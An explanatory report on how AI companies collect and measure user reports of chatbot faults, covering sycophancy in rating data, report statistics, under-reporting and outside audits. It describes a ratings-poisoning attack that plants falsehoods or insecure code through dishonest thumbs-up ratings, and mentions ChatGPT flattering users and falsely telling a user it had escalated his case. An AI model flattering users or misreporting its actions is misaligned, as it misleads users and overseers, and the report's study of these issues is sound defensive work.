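Removing ratings from training wouldn't end sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human judgments about AI answers. In the collection that most favoured agreement, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena still favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points, while people recruited for another collection slightly preferred disagreement.

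Researchers also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A developer that gets a report of flattery should therefore rerun the conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off before attributing the flattery to the ratings.

### Planting false information through ratings

A user can also rate answers dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how someone with an ordinary account might use this to teach a model a falsehood. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for one result and a false one for the other. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up whenever the model gives the false statement. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to other people who never mention a coin.

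The researchers invented an animal called a wag and trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attack. In multiple-choice tests, the model's preference for the false claim that wags exist rose from 5% to 65%. With false financial news, 100 planted ratings still had a strong effect among 10,000 honest ones. Adding honest ratings therefore diluted the attack less than one might expect.

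The attack was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At ordinary volumes of ratings, the model went back to its original knowledge about wags and financial news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it produced the falsehood only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters and could not test the private safeguards of commercial systems.

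Defences were still developing in 2026. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) says earlier defences for training on a fixed set of ratings were aimed at random errors, whereas an attacker can choose which ratings to flip. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this attack can't be used when training relies on automatic rules instead of human preferences. Such rules work for sums or code that a computer can check, but there is no simple rule for whether a chatbot should have asked about a clot.

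A developer that trains on ratings should at least limit how much one account can contribute, check for large groups of similar prompts, and test the new model on the subjects those prompts mention. When users report dangerous advice, it is safer to have someone confirm the fault and write the correct answer before adding the example to the training data.

### What to put in the reply

The chain can now answer the man:

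> Thank you for your report of 3 November. You were right that our chatbot should not have told you to stop taking apixaban. We asked your question 200 times and got the same bad advice 60 times. We have changed the chatbot's instructions, and the advice now appears in about 2% of our tests. A pharmacist will check every answer about stopping a blood thinner while the company that makes the model works on the remaining cases. We recommend that you keep following your own pharmacist's advice. If you think we have missed something, you can reply to this email and a different member of staff will look at it.

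A useful reply tells the reporter what the company found, what it changed and what it hasn't fixed. A reply that only promises to take safety seriously would leave the reporter unsure whether anyone had read the report. If staff couldn't reproduce the fault, they should say how many times they tried and ask for whatever might help, such as the exact wording. If they decide not to fix it, they should explain why.

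Some people can't get a personal reply because they only pressed a feedback button or left no contact address. Anonymous reporters can use a reference number to check on their report on a web page. For everyone else, the company can describe its fixes in its release notes. OpenAI published a longer explanation of this kind in its article about goblins.

Privacy limits what staff can tell someone about another user. In the Doe case, the company could not simply have sent Doe the man's chats, but it could have told her that someone had reviewed her report, whether the company had acted and whom to contact if the threats continued. Even confirming a ban reveals something about the other person, so staff need a rule for when the reporter's safety justifies telling them.

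Security is another reason to leave things out. A company shouldn't publish the exact words its filter looks for, or explain an attack that still works on other products. But it can tell the researcher who found the hidden text that it has reproduced the attack and when it expects to have a fix, so that she can decide when to publish.

### Appealing against a decision

NIST's framework leaves the details of an appeal to each organisation. A simple procedure would let the reporter reply to the decision, explain what staff got wrong and add evidence. Someone who didn't make the first decision should then review the original report, the conversation and any test results, and answer by a stated date.

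Appeals will probably be most useful for reports that went to the wrong team or that staff closed because they couldn't reproduce the fault. When OpenAI's support desk answered Allan Brooks with advice about personalisation settings, a link labelled "This doesn't answer my report" could have sent his case to someone else. People should also be able to appeal if the operator and the developer blame each other. The reviewer can then ask both companies for their test results, so the reporter doesn't have to work out who is at fault.

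An appeal shouldn't delay urgent protection. If the man with the bruises disagrees with the chain's fix, the pharmacist's check should stay in place while someone reviews his appeal. If the company rejects the appeal, it should name any outside body that might help, such as the CERT Coordination Center for a security weakness or, from 2028, California's Attorney General for a consumer complaint about a companion chatbot.

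## Measuring whether a channel works

The pharmacy chain knows that the man with the bruises got a reply and that its chatbot now gives better advice. It is harder to judge whether a channel works in general. The number of reports is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of how well a channel works.

### Why a count of reports can mislead

The number of reports depends on how often the model makes a mistake, how many affected users notice, and how many of those report it. Suppose a model gives bad advice about medicines in 1,000 of every million conversations. If 20% of users notice and 20% of those report it, the developer receives 40 reports. After a new release, the developer receives 80 from the next million conversations.

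The standard error, the amount by which chance would typically move the difference, is the square root of 40 + 80, or about 11. The difference of 40 is about 3.7 standard errors. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand releases, so something has almost certainly changed, but the cause may be something other than the model, such as a newspaper story that week about chatbots and blood thinners.

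| What happened | Faults per million | Users who notice | Those who then report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 40 |
| The model got worse | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 80 |
| The mistakes became more obvious | 1,000 | 40% | 20% | 80 |
| A news story made people readier to report | 1,000 | 20% | 40% | 80 |

A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. If the developer moves the report option into a submenu and half the users give up looking for it, the number of reports halves even though the model hasn't changed.

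The calculation also assumes that each report comes from a different person. If one customer sent 30 of the 80 reports, only 51 people reported, and a rise from 40 to 51 could easily be chance.

Drug regulators also have trouble interpreting report counts. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers 20,854 German reports, lists media attention, new legal requirements and a drug's novelty among the factors that can affect reporting. It warns that nobody can work out how much each contributes to the total. A developer is better placed to separate such effects because it can run experiments on its own product.

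| Check | If the model got worse | If a news story caused the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Give half the users the old version for the next million conversations | About 20 reports from the old version and 40 from the new | About 40 from each |
| Ask both versions the same questions about medicines | The new version gives more bad answers | No real difference |
| Look up when the reported conversations took place | Nearly all after the release | Some from before it |
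| Plot the reports hour by hour | They rise as users move to the new version | They rise when the story appears |
| Count complaints about unrelated subjects | No change | These may rise too |

Splitting users between the old and new versions is the best check if the old one is still safe to run, because a news story should affect both groups equally. Asking both versions the same questions is quicker. If the old version gives bad advice on 10% of a set of difficult questions and the new one on 20%, about 200 answers from each would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading random conversations would take far longer, because staff would have to read about 23,500 with each version to detect a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 faults per million conversations with the same reliability.

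### How many people report, and who they are

Most people who get a bad answer probably tell nobody. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, these programmers had about 6,300 conversations with it, and used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in 2% of conversations and on 0.6% of individual turns. A language model found emotion, mostly annoyance, in the programmers' own messages in about 8% of turns. Its labels matched human judgments 75% of the time. Programmers can be annoyed by a correct answer, so the 8% isn't a count of faults, but it suggests that the buttons miss most dissatisfaction.

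Ratings and written messages can lead a company to opposite conclusions about whether its users are happy. Positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of the user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), because satisfied users often leave without commenting. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that praise was rare, while complaints were frequent later in conversations. But of the 563,612 ratings of Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, 79.8% were thumbs-up.

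Ratings can also miss a real decline. Faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August 2025, yet the share of thumbs-up ratings that month was 83.5%, almost the same as July's 83.7%. It fell to 81.2% in September, while Anthropic was fixing the faults, and returned to 83.7% in October. The dip may have come from the faults or from a change in who was rating. The researchers sampled about the same number of ratings from each full month, so their data can't show whether people rated more often.

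A few people may send most of the reports. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 appointments in which doctors at a large US hospital system used an AI scribe. The doctors sent written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent none, and one sent 151, almost a third of the total. After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, complaints about sleep medicine made up 17% of the rest, but these seem to reflect a single specialist. The researchers therefore could not conclude that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. They also could not treat a lack of comments as a sign of safety, since a doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it.

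People's own interests, and the examples a company gives them, also affect what they report. For *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 university students looked for harmful pictures from an image generator and wrote 164 reports. Of the labels they chose for the groups affected, 37% were race and 32% were gender. No report covered both education and disability, for example. Students who looked at more worked examples found more problems per prompt, but often submitted close variations on the examples. A form that illustrates "harmful" with a racist picture may therefore get more reports of racist pictures and few about anything else.

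In Deng and colleagues' study, an average of about 80% of the people who checked each report said they could understand why its author found the picture harmful. Dozens of reports were still hard to interpret. The students who wrote the reports had been trained and were looking for problems, so ordinary users would probably write less clearly.

### What drug safety suggests about under-reporting

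Researchers have studied under-reporting in medicine for much longer. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a review in which as many as 94% of side effects went unreported. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, even though this skin reaction is life-threatening. But staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs, so reporting rates can differ widely between places.

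More reports don't necessarily mean more harm. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the number of adverse reaction reports in the European database rose after a change in the law, and the increase seems to consist mainly of non-serious reports from people who aren't health professionals.

A developer shouldn't apply these percentages to chatbots, because a user may never realise that an answer was wrong. But it can use the method in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022), which compared side effects that people reported unprompted with those found in a study that actively looked for them, adjusting both for the amount of medicine involved.

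A developer could ask trained staff to review a random sample of conversations. If they find 20 cases of bad advice about medicines in 20,000 conversations, the true rate is probably between 600 and 1,500 cases per million conversations. With 40 reports per million conversations, between 3% and 7% of cases lead to a report. The real share may be lower, because reviewers will miss cases that only the user could recognise.

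### A test for groups that a fault affects more

Reports can also help a developer find out whether a fault affects some groups of users more than others. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all users.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations are in Portuguese, but 20% of the reports about medicines concern those conversations. Portuguese speakers may get more bad answers, or they may just be more likely to report them. The developer has to assume that, for the same number of faults, no group sends more than *b* times as many reports as the average. If the test then shows that a group's share of reports is more than *β* times its share of users, the fault affects that group at least *β*/*b* times as often as the average. With *β* = 2 and *b* = 1.25, that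 is 1.6 times as often.

The developer can run the test after every new report. An ordinary statistical test would give too many false alarms if repeated that often, so one version of the new test works like a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary £1 for each group and bets that the group sends more than *β* times its expected share of reports. For Portuguese speakers, with an expected share of 5% and *β* = 2, that means more than 10%. In a simplified version, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.9, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 10% of reports come from the group, the developer neither gains nor loses money on average.

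If the developer tests 20 groups and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm, it raises the alarm when a group's money reaches £200 (20 divided by 0.1). If 20% of reports came from Portuguese speakers, reaching £200 would take about 120 reports. The researchers' version also adjusts the bet sizes as reports arrive.

The test requires the developer to know each group's share of users, which is easier for languages than for race or age, and to choose a believable *b*. Its basic version also assumes that reports are independent, so one doctor who sends 151 comments could set off a false alarm.

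Dai, Gradu and colleagues first tried the test on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With *β* = 2, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been in February or March 2021. The same versions flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month US regulators authorised a vaccine for 12-to-15-year-olds. This is impressive, although the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

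For a second trial, they simulated complaints using 2019 data on US mortgage applications, to find groups in which lenders more often refused people with healthy finances. With 115 groups, the betting version needed an average of about 400 to 640 reports to flag the first group at *β* = 1.2, and 4,600 to 16,400 at *β* = 1.8. At *β* = 1.2, the true risk for the groups it flagged first averaged at least 1.65 times the overall rate. This is weaker evidence than the vaccine trial because nobody knows how real applicants would have complained.

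A news story that makes everyone twice as likely to report leaves each group's share of reports unchanged, so it shouldn't set off this test. The test would also miss a fault that affects everyone equally, so the developer needs to watch the overall rate as well. A story published only in Brazil could still set off the test by raising the share of reports in Portuguese.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

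People who can't resolve a problem with a company may complain to a regulator. Gizmodo asked the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, for a year's complaints about ChatGPT and learned there had been 93. Some were about subscriptions that people couldn't cancel, and others were about bad instructions, including advice on feeding a puppy, which then got sick.

FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a set of complaints about OpenAI released by the commission, shows why some people complained there. A customer in Taiwan wrote that ChatGPT's instructions had wiped drives containing evidence for a lawsuit, and that OpenAI had failed to provide human support. A bereaved parent described an abhorrent joke about child abuse that came up in a conversation after their son's funeral. The parent's complaint begins, "This may not be the right place for this". The parent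 had screenshots, and a report option on the answer would have suited this case well, but the parent doesn't mention trying one.

These complaints are a reason to check OpenAI's channels, but they can't show how often the channels fail. Nobody has verified them, and there are only 93, for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Some complainants reached the company but disliked its answer, such as a subscriber whose deleted account OpenAI refused to restore. One person had lost money to a fake job site that used OpenAI's name. Others offered ChatGPT's own "admissions" as proof of wrongdoing, but these are weak evidence, since ChatGPT told Allan Brooks it had escalated his case when it had not.

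A regulator can also handle every complaint and still miss a pattern. In their paper on aggregating reports, Dai and colleagues explain that another US agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, passes complaints to banks, which must respond. They know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found troubling trends in them. A company that measures only how many people it has answered could miss patterns in the same way.

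### Figures that a company should keep

| Figure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reading | Hours until a person reads the report, at each level of urgency, with the slowest 5% shown separately | A good average can hide a few reports that nobody opened |
| Closure | The share of reports closed, divided by outcome | Staff can close a report without solving anything |
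| Recurrence | The share of fixed faults that return in later versions | A company that never retests will find none |
| Reporting share | Reports divided by the number of cases estimated from a random sample | Reviewers miss faults that only the user could notice |
| First warning | The share of known faults that staff first learned of from users | A low share may mean that testing is good |

The closure figure needs categories that separate fixes from polite refusals. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. The project team linked each of more than 107 user comments to an investigation record and gave it one of six outcomes, including a deployed fix, a question back to the clinician, and an explanation that the product was working as designed. Such a system would record a fix for the man's report but not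 for the first answers Brooks received from support.

### A procedure for an outside assessor

A journalist, researcher or customer can learn a good deal about a channel without the company's help.

1. **Find the channel unaided.** Ask 20 people who have never used it to report an invented problem, stopping before they send anything. Include some without an account. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's routes, so experts need this test too. If all 20 succeed, the true success rate is probably above 86%. If only five people try and all succeed, it could be as low as 55%.
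2. **File harmless test reports.** Use real but minor mistakes, and spread about 20 reports over different routes, languages and times of day. Never invent a person in danger, because staff may leave a real emergency to deal with it. Test urgent reports only by arrangement with a manager who doesn't tell the reviewers when to expect them.
3. **Time the replies.** Record the automatic receipt separately from the first reply that deals with the content. Check again after 30 days.
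4. **Ask for closure and recurrence figures.** Ask how the company defines both terms, and to see a few closed cases with personal details removed. An auditor appointed under California's companion chatbot law should be able to compare the answers with internal records, but a journalist may have to take the company's word.
5. **Compare with faults that became public elsewhere.** List faults from news reports, court cases and social media, and ask when the first user reported each one and when staff recognised it.

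Suppose the assessor lists 20 public faults and the company had already received reports of 12 of them. The channel caught 60%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The rate is probably lower for faults that never became public, since those tend to affect fewer people.

Public posts can also suggest questions for an assessor. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Dai and colleagues report that posts on that Reddit forum about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for therapy, began to increase much faster around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. They believe someone could have spotted this almost as it happened, but caution that posts can't establish the cause or how common such use was. An assessor could ask OpenAI when its staff noticed a similar change in users' reports.

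### What companies publish now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish regular figures on how many reports they get about their models' behaviour, how soon a person reads them, how many lead to a fix, or how often fixed faults return. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of particular failures, and Google has disclosed how much it has paid in bounties. Research papers add some figures on ratings, such as those for Claude and Google's internal coding assistant.

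A count of reports would add little on its own, so companies should publish the number of reports per million conversations, the results of a random sample, and any changes to the reporting option that could have affected the numbers.

If companies won't publish these figures, outsiders can collect reports themselves. Dai and colleagues describe how Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used a browser extension to gather reports from YouTube viewers about videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.
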